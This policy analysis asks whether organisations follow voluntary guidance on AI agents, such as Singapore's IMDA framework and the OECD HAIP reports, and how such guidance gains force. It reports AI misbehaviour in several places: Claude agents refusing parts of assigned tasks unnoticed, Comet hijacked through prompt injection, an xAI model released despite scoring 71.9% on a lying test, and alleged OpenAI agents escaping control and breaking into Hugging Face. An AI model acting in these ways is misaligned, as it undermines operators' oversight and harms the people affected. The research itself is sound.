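The shop would need almost eight years of records in total, and its agent would have changed many times by then. Fifty similar shops that pooled their records would need only about a month from before the change and a month from after it. The shop could also send the agent the same few hundred doctored photos before and after the change. That would test the control quickly, though only against those photos.

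### A bank that was already doing it

IMDA uses Bank of Singapore's memo-writing agents to illustrate the framework's first dimension, assessing and limiting risk. The bank launched the tool in June 2025, according to OCBC's *Private Banking*, seven months before version 1.0 of the framework. Relationship managers were already reviewing each draft when Bank of Singapore (2025) announced the tool that October, so the framework can't be why they review them.

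The bank credited the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), which it applies to all its in-house AI tools. Singapore's financial regulator published principles under that name in 2018, so the bank may better illustrate the adoption of an older voluntary document.

The bank described an existing system under one of IMDA's headings, which supports classifying its use of the Singapore framework as mapping. Its emphasis also changed with the audience. In October it said that agentic systems "independently start tasks", but in the case study its agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the first was about agentic AI in general. But a company can stress a product's independence when promoting it and its limits when describing it to a government agency, without changing the product.

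Cases like this are likely to be common, because IMDA set out to collect existing good practice. The framework could still help such a firm. Mapping might reveal a gap, or a compliance officer might cite the framework when someone proposes cutting human review to save money. In the second case the framework would have preserved a control, but a search for changes would not detect that.

### A vendor that advertises alignment

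Eleven days after Singapore launched its agentic AI framework, the security company Armor offered to help businesses in five countries "operationalize these new requirements", although the framework contains no requirements. Armor made the offer in a press release, *Singapore Launches World's First Agentic AI Governance Framework* (2026), which also promoted the company's platform for security teams.

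Armor's founder said the framework recognised what the company had been telling its clients, which suggests that Armor saw little need to change its own practice. The only measured result in the release is that a health technology company cut its average response time by a factor of 29 after hiring Armor. The release does not link that improvement to the framework.

This is evidence only of endorsement. Armor might still increase uptake among its customers. A customer that read the press release and then gave each of its agents a separate account would have changed its practice, and the customer's own records would be the evidence.

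The endorsements at the launch were similar. In MDDI's announcement, April Chin of Resaro, an AI assurance provider, said the framework filled "a critical gap in policy guidance". Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* also quoted executives from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, one of whom mentioned Google's own protocols for agents. Unsurprisingly, none of the three described any change their company had made because of the framework, since it had only just come out.

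### A shop that has never read it

Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a supplier that followed IMDA's advice. The agent has its own identity and a payment cap, and it refuses large refunds when no manager is available. The shop's owner has never heard of IMDA. A survey would record the shop as unaware of the framework, but an inspector would find many of the recommended controls there because the supplier built them in.

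Now suppose the shop's accountant insisted on the same controls after a month of heavy losses, and neither the accountant nor the supplier knew of the framework. The inspector would find the same controls, but the framework would not have influenced the decision to use them.

Whether this difference matters depends on why someone is asking. A customer whose money is at risk cares only whether the controls exist, but a government deciding whether to pay for another version of the framework needs to know whether the last one had any effect. The government should therefore count the supplier's controls and leave out the accountant's.

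Default settings may be the most promising way to reach small businesses, which have little time to read more than fifty pages. But inherited controls are easy to lose, because an owner who doesn't know why the agent refuses large refunds at midnight may turn that setting off.

### The case studies in version 1.5

Rajah & Tann chose one case study from version 1.5 to illustrate each of the framework's four dimensions. All four case studies are detailed enough to compare with the stages of uptake.

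| Organisation | Dimension | Control | Reported result | Figure that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Assess and bound the risks | Sorts IT requests into three tiers, with biweekly audits of a sample of the automated ones | Replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees | Share of audited requests that the agent got wrong |
| Tencent | Make humans accountable | Requires approval by default before its coding agent edits files, runs commands or makes network requests | None | How often users reject a harmful request |
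| GovTech | Technical controls | Releases coding assistants in phases, and tests its safeguards with simulated attacks | Lessons from the first phase, without figures | Incidents and blocked attacks in each phase |
| Workday | End-user responsibility | Tells users what its agents can't do, and explains sensitive recommendations along with their uncertainties | None | How often users overrule a bad recommendation |

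Dayos's savings came from replacing its old system with an agent, not from limiting what the agent could do. The same is true of the most striking figures from other contributors. Cyber Sierra cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, and Bank of Singapore cut report writing from ten days to one hour. A company that removed all its checkpoints might report even faster times. Bank of Singapore also said its reports had become substantially more accurate but gave no error rate.

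All four case studies are evidence of mapping, because each describes controls that fit one of IMDA's headings. None names the framework as the reason for a control. Workday cites its own Responsible AI standards. Dayos and Tencent don't date their controls, so a reader can't tell whether either company changed anything after January.

GovTech changed its practice by introducing sandboxes and simplifying its tool connections, but it credited these changes to lessons from its first phase, which began three months before version 1.0. IMDA also drew on GovTech's earlier work.

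Another contributor, the drug company MSD, was building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and planned to finish it before allowing the higher levels of autonomy. MSD didn't give the framework as a reason either.

The framework may still have had an effect. IMDA asked for examples of how organisations could apply its advice, so contributors had no particular reason to explain what had prompted each control. They also had just under 17 weeks between the two versions, very little time to read the advice, rebuild a system, measure the result and write it up.

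The larger problem is that the organisations volunteered and wrote these accounts themselves, choosing which agent to describe and which results to include. Even for City Developments Limited, which had an outside firm test its system for leaks, the framework describes the test method but gives no count of failures.

Independent evidence may become easier to get. In October 2026 IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). An accredited tester could check whether a company's approval screen stops a bad payment. To show that the company had improved, the tester would also need results from before the change.

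### Why adoption is difficult

An organisation can understand a framework, produce all the recommended documents and still not control its AI any better. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) studied this problem with a simulation of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI in general. They set the simulation in consumer lending and had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles: a senior executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the person who runs the AI system.

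Each simulated employee dealt with one of two systems. The first was a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan. The second was a "copilot", a language model that helps underwriters, the staff who decide on loans. The employee also faced one of three problems:

- a borderline rejection with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group
- a gradual change in how staff used the system, with too much reliance on it

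These choices make 24 combinations. Simons and Broniatowski generated five responses for each, or 120 in total, and had a language model score them. They distinguished governance activity, such as policies, dashboards and committees, from governance value, which means the activity helps the organisation notice a problem, decide what to do or correct it. Risk reduction was a separate score, and a response earned full credit only if it described a concrete way the work would make harm less likely or less severe.

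All 120 responses earned full credit for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Only 57 earned full credit for governance value, and 22 for risk reduction. The table shows how many of the 20 responses in each situation earned full credit.

| Problem | Scoring model: governance value | Scoring model: risk reduction | Copilot: governance value | Copilot: risk reduction |
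|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly justified rejection | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Apparent disparity | 13 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Changing use and over-reliance | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The two systems did about equally well on governance value, but the copilot did much worse on risk reduction. A lender can change a scoring model's threshold or check its results for bias. With the copilot, much of the risk lies in how underwriters use its suggestions, which is harder to see and correct.

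The shop has both kinds of problem. A cap on refunds is easy to find and adjust, like a threshold in a scoring model. A manager's habit of approving requests without reading them is more like the copilot problem, and writing another policy may not change it.

Role made an even larger difference. All 30 responses from the senior executive earned full credit for governance value, compared with 18 from the business-line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the person running the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority rather than better reasoning. The people closest to a system may notice a problem first but be unable to pause the system or pay for a correction. A clerk in the shop might report that managers approve refunds in five seconds, but only the owner can hire another reviewer.

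This result follows partly from the scoring method. A response could score well on whether its work could move through the organisation only if it had a strong connection to someone with authority, which executives already have. Those scores exactly matched the governance value scores in every role, and Simons and Broniatowski warn against treating the two as separate findings.

Other important limits are that the study used simulated employees, a single industry and a scoring system that nobody has validated. Because 22 out of 120 is the share of written proposals that a language model rated convincing, it can't be read as the rate at which real companies reduce risk. The test was probably too generous in one respect, because the simulated employees knew unusually well who could make which decisions.

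Distinguishing activity from value still helps when judging uptake. A new dashboard or committee shouldn't count as changed practice until it affects a decision, a permission or the way people work. Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST's guidance connect each activity to the decision it should improve and to someone with the authority to act. They also think it is useful for an organisation to discover what it can't control. If the shop's owner learns through mapping that the supplier's logs are unavailable, they can at least decide whether to accept that risk.

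### What professionals reported in 2025

Some evidence from organisations predates the Singapore framework. *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations* (Ackerman, 2025) reports a two-week online survey of 44 professionals who worked with large North American organisations. About 60% were in the technology industry. The survey used multiple-choice and open-ended questions about how these organisations were adapting their own responsible-AI frameworks to agents.

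Most respondents, 86%, thought their organisation's framework needed improvement to deal with agents. Only 48% felt well prepared for future advances, and 41% said they clearly understood how agents affected their policies. Respondents often wanted more controls, such as kill switches and human oversight, but some said leaders lacked even basic knowledge of AI. An organisation with such leaders would struggle to get past awareness, since they would have to approve any costly change.

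When Ackerman asked respondents which parts of their frameworks most needed work, the fewest chose stakeholder engagement, which includes consulting the people an AI system affects. Ackerman finds this concerning. Some respondents may have thought their existing processes were good enough, but respondents also rarely mentioned stakeholder engagement in their open-ended answers.

Ackerman recruited respondents through professional networks and LinkedIn, so the percentages don't represent businesses in general. Only 44 people responded, so each answer moves a result by more than two percentage points. The survey was anonymous and relied on what people said about their own organisations, without checking their policies or systems.

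Respondents also often confused agents with generative AI in general, and one complained that vendors were "putting agentic labels on things that aren't agents". Someone who reports that they adapted a framework for agents may therefore be describing rules for a chatbot. It would help researchers tell the difference if they asked which tools the system can use and what it can do without approval.

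## What developers and deployers report doing

Since Ackerman's small 2025 survey, the OECD has collected fuller accounts of how organisations control their agents. Most come from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, through which organisations report how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The OECD also interviewed practitioners. In both cases, organisations described their own practices. An academic index of what agent developers publish and a survey of the security staff who protect AI systems provide outside views.

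### The HAIP 2.0 reports

The OECD revised the HAIP questionnaire in 2026, partly to cover agents, and launched version 2.0 in late May. Thirty-one organisations submitted reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents, ranging from a handful of internal research agents to agentic features in thousands of product releases. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, counts the practices the 26 reported.

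| Reported practice | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| Agents covered in risk management over the system's lifecycle | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, not only the model | 8 | 31% |

The eight organisations in the last row consider which tools an agent can use, what data and memory it can reach, which systems it connects to and what work it supports. This matters for the refund agent because a test of the model alone might show how often it misreads an order number, but not that the payment system has no cap. One micro-enterprise checks each AI tool for its "agentic surface", meaning what the tool can reach and what it could do without a person. A small shop could do a basic version of this check.

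These figures don't all measure the same thing. The OECD's questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has a box for "specific risk identification practices for agentic AI capabilities" and asks anyone who ticks it to give details. The OECD describes the 20 organisations in nearly the same words, so that figure probably counts ticks, and a company that had done very little about agents could have ticked the box. The other two figures seem to depend on what organisations wrote in their own words, so the eight would leave out a company that assesses whole systems but didn't mention it.

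The responses from the six organisations that have agents but reported no specific way of identifying the agents' risks may be the most informative. Organisations have good reason to tick boxes that make them look good in a public report, so a box left empty is more believable than a ticked one.

The OECD publishes each report in full without reviewing or verifying it, and warns that taking part doesn't certify that an organisation complies with the code. Participation is voluntary. Of the 31 participants listed, nine are French, seven are Japanese and six are American. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. None is listed under Singapore, the UK or Australia, so the list shows little about how organisations based in those countries have responded to their own governments' guidance.

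Brookings, a research institution in Washington, reviewed the first version of the framework and found that the individual reports were hard to compare and that the framework's purpose and audience were uncertain. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows part of the difficulty, because its answer on how the company defines and classifies risks begins with "Please see" and refers readers to other material. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make comparison somewhat easier, because readers can count them.

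Microsoft, one of the reporting companies, helped design the form by taking part in the informal task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. It gave the OECD practical advice on what companies can answer. It might also have steered the questions away from what companies would rather not answer, though there is no evidence that it did. Microsoft has argued that nobody can properly assess progress while each organisation measures AI risks in its own way.

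### The OECD's interviews

The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with practitioners about how their organisations use agents. The OECD approached 74 organisations and interviewed the 25 that agreed in time. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where someone could validate the result and where mistakes were limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point and then required a person to review or approve the next step.

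PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a detailed summary of the OECD's interviews from a Korean developers' forum, adds that organisations commonly required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deleting data. This closely matches the checkpoints that IMDA suggests. The interviews don't show how well the approvals work, because a reviewer would count as a human checkpoint even if they approved many unsafe requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on what the screen showed them.

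The labels for oversight are also unreliable. The OECD study uses "human-on-the-loop" for a customer-support system in which the agent drafts replies and staff check, edit and send them. Under IMDA's four levels, this system would be much closer to "agent proposes, human operates", the level with the most human involvement. A count of organisations with a human "on the loop" could therefore include some where staff send every message and others where they only watch.

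Interviewees also described unsolved problems. They lacked good tools for evaluating agents, worried about prompt injection, and found it unclear who is responsible when an agent's work crosses several organisations. Some also found that models performed worse in languages other than English and cost more to run, because the software splits the same text into more pieces.

Of the 25 organisations, 13 both develop and deploy agents, seven only deploy them, and two, Anthropic and Microsoft, appear only as developers. The other three are the mobile industry association GSMA, IMDA itself, and the Japanese communications ministry, which took part as a regulator. IMDA's inclusion slightly weakens the study as evidence that organisations follow IMDA's advice.

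At least ten of the 25 interviewees, including Fujitsu, Salesforce and TELUS, also filed a HAIP report in 2026. When the interviews and the HAIP reports agree, it may be because the same companies contributed to both.

### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids one weakness of the OECD's evidence, because developers don't choose whether to be in it. The researchers selected 30 widely used or commercially important agents and used public documents and correspondence with the companies to record 45 pieces of information about each. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things outside itself, so a shop's fixed refund program wouldn't count.

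Eight of the 45 items concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

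The enterprise platforms, which a business like the shop would be most likely to buy, disclosed the least. Only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

Several gaps are in controls that IMDA and other issuers recommend. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. The researchers found none for four agents that can run on their own, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping them all, so the shop might have to halt its deliveries to stop a faulty refund agent. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system.

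A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so a missing entry doesn't mean that the control is missing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index therefore probably understates what developers do. It could also overstate what they do, since the researchers recorded what companies had published and didn't test whether the controls worked.

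Google and Microsoft were both among the OECD's interviewees, none of whom reported unrestricted autonomy. Yet Staufer and colleagues list Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio among the platforms whose agents can run with no human involvement during a task, for example when a new email triggers them. Both accounts can be true, because "no unrestricted autonomy" doesn't rule out agents that run unsupervised. A refund agent with a $100 cap is restricted even if nobody ever reviews what it pays.

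### Developers' policies and system cards

A company's policy on agents describes what it intends to do. A system card gives more specific evidence because it reports the developer's tests and safeguards for a particular product. Half of the 30 agents in the index were backed by a published safety or trust framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Only four had a system card covering the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The rest had at best a card for the underlying model, which can't show how the model behaves once it has a payment tool. According to the AI Agent Index website, which still carries the 2025 edition, developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

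OpenAI's record varies by product. Its card for ChatGPT Agent covers misuse, false statements and cyber capabilities, among other risks. The agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as completing an online purchase, and it signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can confirm where they came from. By contrast, OpenAI offers safeguards only as optional modules on its platform for building agents, and gives little information on built-in protections. The platform is also one of those whose finished agents can run without a person involved.

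In *Responsible AI in 2026*, Microsoft describes looking beyond single models to how models, agents, tools, data and people interact. The company says it increasingly works on controls such as agent identities, tool permissions and the monitoring of actions, all of which appear in IMDA's advice. Staufer and colleagues counted Microsoft among the companies with the most extensive safety reporting, but found no system card specific to its Copilot agents. They stopped collecting data for their index at the end of 2025, so Microsoft may have published one since.

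In April 2026, Anthropic published five principles for trustworthy agents, covering human oversight and prompt injection (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Agent Safety Framework as AI Autonomy Risks Mount*). Anthropic has also disclosed a failure of human oversight. The investment platform Webull, citing Anthropic's account of its alignment research, reported that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task without their operators noticing. A manual review found the problem three days later.

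Anthropic found the lapse through a manual review and published it. A company that never ran such a review would have nothing to disclose, so the disclosure does not show that Anthropic supervises its agents worse than its competitors do. Ranking developers by the failures they disclose would favor those that don't look for failures.

Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of its browser agent, Comet. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to hijack Comet, including planting commands in web pages. Once a user starts the agent, it continues without asking for approval.

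### What deployers rely on

Enterprise developers leave many safety decisions to their customers. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and run in the background without approval. How deployers use such settings therefore matters at least as much as which settings developers offer.

The best recent evidence on how deployers secure AI comes from a 2026 survey of more than 300 security professionals by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, which covers AI in general, including agents. Zeltser (2026) writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents most often protected AI with general security tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud products came next, followed by controls the organisation had built itself and, last, products made specifically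 for AI security.

This is partly what the guidance recommends, although an ordinary virus scanner won't notice a prompt injection in a customer's photo.

Three parts of an agentic system were the least likely to have dedicated controls:

- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to its tools and data (much the same as what the Australian Signals Directorate calls the harness)
- the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that pass through the agent as it works
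- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials it uses

Respondents most often named two of these, the data passing through the agent and the agent's identity, as their greatest worries. Many of them therefore seem to know where the problem is but haven't yet dealt with it, so another guide explaining that agents need identities would do little to help. Some may be safer than their answer suggests, because a company whose general login system covers its agents well could truthfully report no dedicated control.

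Responsibility was often unclear as well. The head of security or a central security team was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not settled who was accountable. A quarter of respondents therefore had no single person or team clearly in charge, which PwC's named owners are meant to prevent.

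Respondents who hadn't settled accountability were about twice as likely as those whose head of security was accountable to have no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. Zeltser suggests that many of these organisations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is plausible, but one respondent in eight is only about 40 people. Another explanation may be that some organisations have barely started using AI, so they have neither an accountable owner nor much to protect.

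Zeltser and Yu recruited volunteers, and they promote a matrix for planning AI security and a catalogue of products that fit it. Their finding that buyers mostly use what they already have is somewhat easier to believe because it doesn't obviously help promote the catalogue.

### What the figures can prove

In the HAIP reports and the interviews, some organisations, including several of the largest developers, say they control agents in ways that resemble official guidance. These sources can't establish how common this is, because organisations with strong controls are more likely to come forward. One motive for doing so is competitive advantage, which a company with weak controls would not gain by describing them. OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, about Salesforce's view of the scheme, names this motive in its title.

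The typical volunteer is also clearly much more experienced with agents than the typical business. Some 84% of the HAIP reporters build or deploy agents. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them. Large-scale use is much rarer. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 8% of organisations were scaling up agents in marketing and sales, and 5% in risk, legal and compliance work. These surveys asked different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

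The interview study has a similar problem, because 49 of the 74 organisations the OECD approached did not take part. None of the 25 interviewed organisations ran agents without any limits, but all 49 of the others might have. Based on the interviews alone, the share among all 74 could be anywhere from zero to 66%. The top of that range is very unlikely given what else is known about businesses.

Even if the interviewees were a random sample and answered honestly, the interviews could miss a practice found at one deployer in ten. Counting IMDA, 21 interviewees deploy agents. If a share *p* of all deployers gave agents unrestricted autonomy, the chance of finding none among 21 would be (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 13%. The OECD study presents its results as illustrations and describes them as organisations' perspectives, not independent measurements.

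Honest people can also misdescribe their own organisations. The person who fills in a HAIP report or gives an interview is probably a policy or product manager, who may know that large refunds need approval but not that the clerk approves each one in five seconds. An auditor could discover this from the approval records, but none of the studies here checked such records.

The figures are weakest as evidence that guidance caused the reported practices. A tick on the HAIP form records a practice but not the reason for it, and some common controls predate the newest guidance. Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting data on 31 December 2025, three weeks before Singapore launched its framework and four months before the six security agencies issued their joint advice. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent already asked for approval before checkout, and four browser agents stopped for high-risk steps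 such as payments. The 2026 guidance matches these controls but can't have caused them. Older documents might have, such as OpenAI's 2023 paper, which proposed human approval for some actions. Banks also required second signatures long before anyone wrote about agents.

Companies may also influence the guidance. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce all contributed to version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, so when they later report practices that match it, the match may partly reflect their own advice.

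The HAIP reports don't yet allow a before-and-after comparison on agents, because the OECD only added agents to the form in 2026. The OECD plans an analytical report on submissions received by 15 January 2027, and a later round with the same questions would show, for example, whether the number of organisations that assess whole systems had risen from eight. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, so there is a stable group to follow. However, some organisations drop out. Amazon and SoftBank reported in 2025 but were not on the list by late November 2026. If the organisations with the weakest controls stop reporting, the average will improve even if no organisation changes its practices.

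Even a real improvement could come from better products, the incidents of summer 2026 or customers' demands rather than from guidance. Isolating the effect of guidance requires comparing organisations it reached with similar ones it didn't. That is difficult for a free document on a public website, because anyone can read it. An agency could, however, give a randomly chosen half of a group of small businesses practical help in applying its framework, then send every business's agent the same doctored photos.

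Such a trial wouldn't have to be large. Suppose that 40% of the unassisted shops' agents would pay a false claim, and that help would reduce this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

or about 160 shops in all. The trial would measure the effect of help with the framework, which is more than publishing it, but for an owner with no time to read fifty pages the help may be the part that counts.

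## Whether voluntary guidance is enough, and how it gains force

The case for keeping guidance on AI agents voluntary has four premises: agents change faster than statutes, agencies can revise guidance quickly, organisations have their own reasons to follow it, and existing law already covers the harm agents cause. All four are partly true, but the third is the weakest, at least for the companies that build the most capable models.

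### Agents change faster than statutes

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, compared the dates of 18 laws, standards and catalogues of AI risk with the roughly eighteen-month rise of agents. It reported that lawmakers and standards bodies had finished every framework with binding obligations before or during that rise (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*). The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024.

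Eticas also checked which of the 18 cover risks specific to agents. Five had a close match: AIUC-1 (a standard with controls for agents), a Cloud Security Alliance profile, a list of ten risks from the security group OWASP, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and an academic catalogue. The AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework had weaker matches, and the other eleven had none. None of the five is a law, which supports the premise.

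Eticas, which sells audits, did the matching itself and left out Singapore's framework. A law can apply to agents without mentioning them, as the UK regulators concluded about their own rules. So the comparison shows that auditors will find little about agents in the older texts, but it doesn't show that agents are exempt from the law.

The strongest objection to this premise is that the shop faces no penalty for ignoring up-to-date guidance, while breaking an old consumer law can still cost it money. Legislators can also avoid much of the speed problem by putting a general duty in the statute and leaving the details to guidance. For instance, a law could require that deployers be able to stop their agents and leave the method to guidance.

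### Guidance is quick to revise

Few legislatures could revise a law as quickly as IMDA revised its framework, which went from version 1.0 to version 1.5 in just under 17 weeks and changed again 16 days later.

But an organisation that can revise a document quickly can weaken it as well as strengthen it. The best evidence comes from AI companies' own safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do about the results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to about 48%.

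When companies published explanations of their revisions, they didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and they didn't mention 30% even in general terms. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a framework, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

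Zhu and several language models did all the coding, and no other person checked it independently. The coders disagreed most about whether an announcement was clear, so the 64% figure is less certain than the 75%.

IMDA doesn't sell agents, so it has less reason than developers to loosen its advice. But it too made changes in version 1.5 that it didn't list. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it makes the text stricter or looser. IMDA could do this voluntarily with little effort, and it would help businesses that had built their controls around the January text.

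### Organisations have their own reasons to follow guidance

Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, explained in an OECD article in July why the company takes part in the HAIP reporting framework. Countries define risk and transparency differently, which she considers a bigger obstacle than most technical problems. A shared framework gives companies a common language for describing their controls. This is a believable motive for a company that sells software in many countries.

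HAIP also overlaps with EU law. Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, report that 80% of the questions in HAIP 2.0 touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. That is about 46% of all the questions. A company can reuse evidence it gathered for the EU in a HAIP report, which makes volunteering less work. But this reduces the work only if the law has already made the company gather that evidence.

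The shop has no such problem with foreign regulators. Its main reason to follow IMDA's advice is that false refunds cost it money.

These motives weaken when a safeguard is expensive and competitors don't use it. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals kept building. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more broadly that when one laboratory lowers its standards,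 the others have a commercial reason to follow.

Voluntary advice probably works best for cheap controls that protect the organisation itself. A refund cap costs a shop almost nothing, but an AI developer that pauses for long could lose its lead. There is little direct evidence on whether guidance on agents works, since the organisations in IMDA's case studies didn't name the framework as their reason for adopting a control.

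### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

AI companies' promises to governments have a longer record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described.

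The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero on that commitment.

These scores measure what outsiders could verify, not how many promises the companies kept. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep some security details private. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, and some commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. A high score also doesn't show that a company changed anything because of its promise.

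Companies have less excuse for not publishing something they promised to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. Eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Even a published threshold may leave room for dispute about when it applies. Gallagher writes that in August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to a model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent.

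OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as "High", which should have triggered extra safeguards under its own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could decide the matter before release.

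Gallagher's cases come from the Midas Project's records of companies that bent or dropped their commitments, so they can't show how often companies keep such commitments. They do show that a company can interpret its own rule in its favour when a product is ready.

The record may not apply to ordinary deployers. The shop has made no public promise to follow IMDA's advice, so it has less commercial pressure to find a loophole, and researchers have no promise to check.

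### Existing law already covers harm

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state relied on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

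If California wins, the case will support the view that old laws can deal with agents. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and someone has to know about it to sue. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide what to report after such incidents, and when and how to report it.

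Criminal law has a different gap. In June, President Trump told the US Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing computer-crime laws against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That clearly covers a thief who sends an agent to steal data, but it is less clear how it would apply to a developer whose agents broke in without being told to.

Small losses are also a problem. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer a $40 refund, the customer may have a good legal claim, but pursuing it could easily cost more than $40.

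### How voluntary text gains force

Guidance can become difficult to ignore without a new statute. The table gives the main routes, using examples from earlier sections where they fit.

| Route | What gives the text force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party can sue | Hypothetical: the shop requires its supplier to follow the Singapore framework |
| Public procurement | The government won't buy from firms that don't comply | The UK considered this for AI Management Essentials, then dropped it |
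| Certification | Customers ask for a certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI |
| Insurance | The insurer charges more or refuses cover | Hypothetical: the shop pays less if it caps daily refunds |
| Sector supervisor | The body that supervises a firm expects it to comply | Bank of Singapore applies fairness and accountability principles that its regulator published in 2018 |
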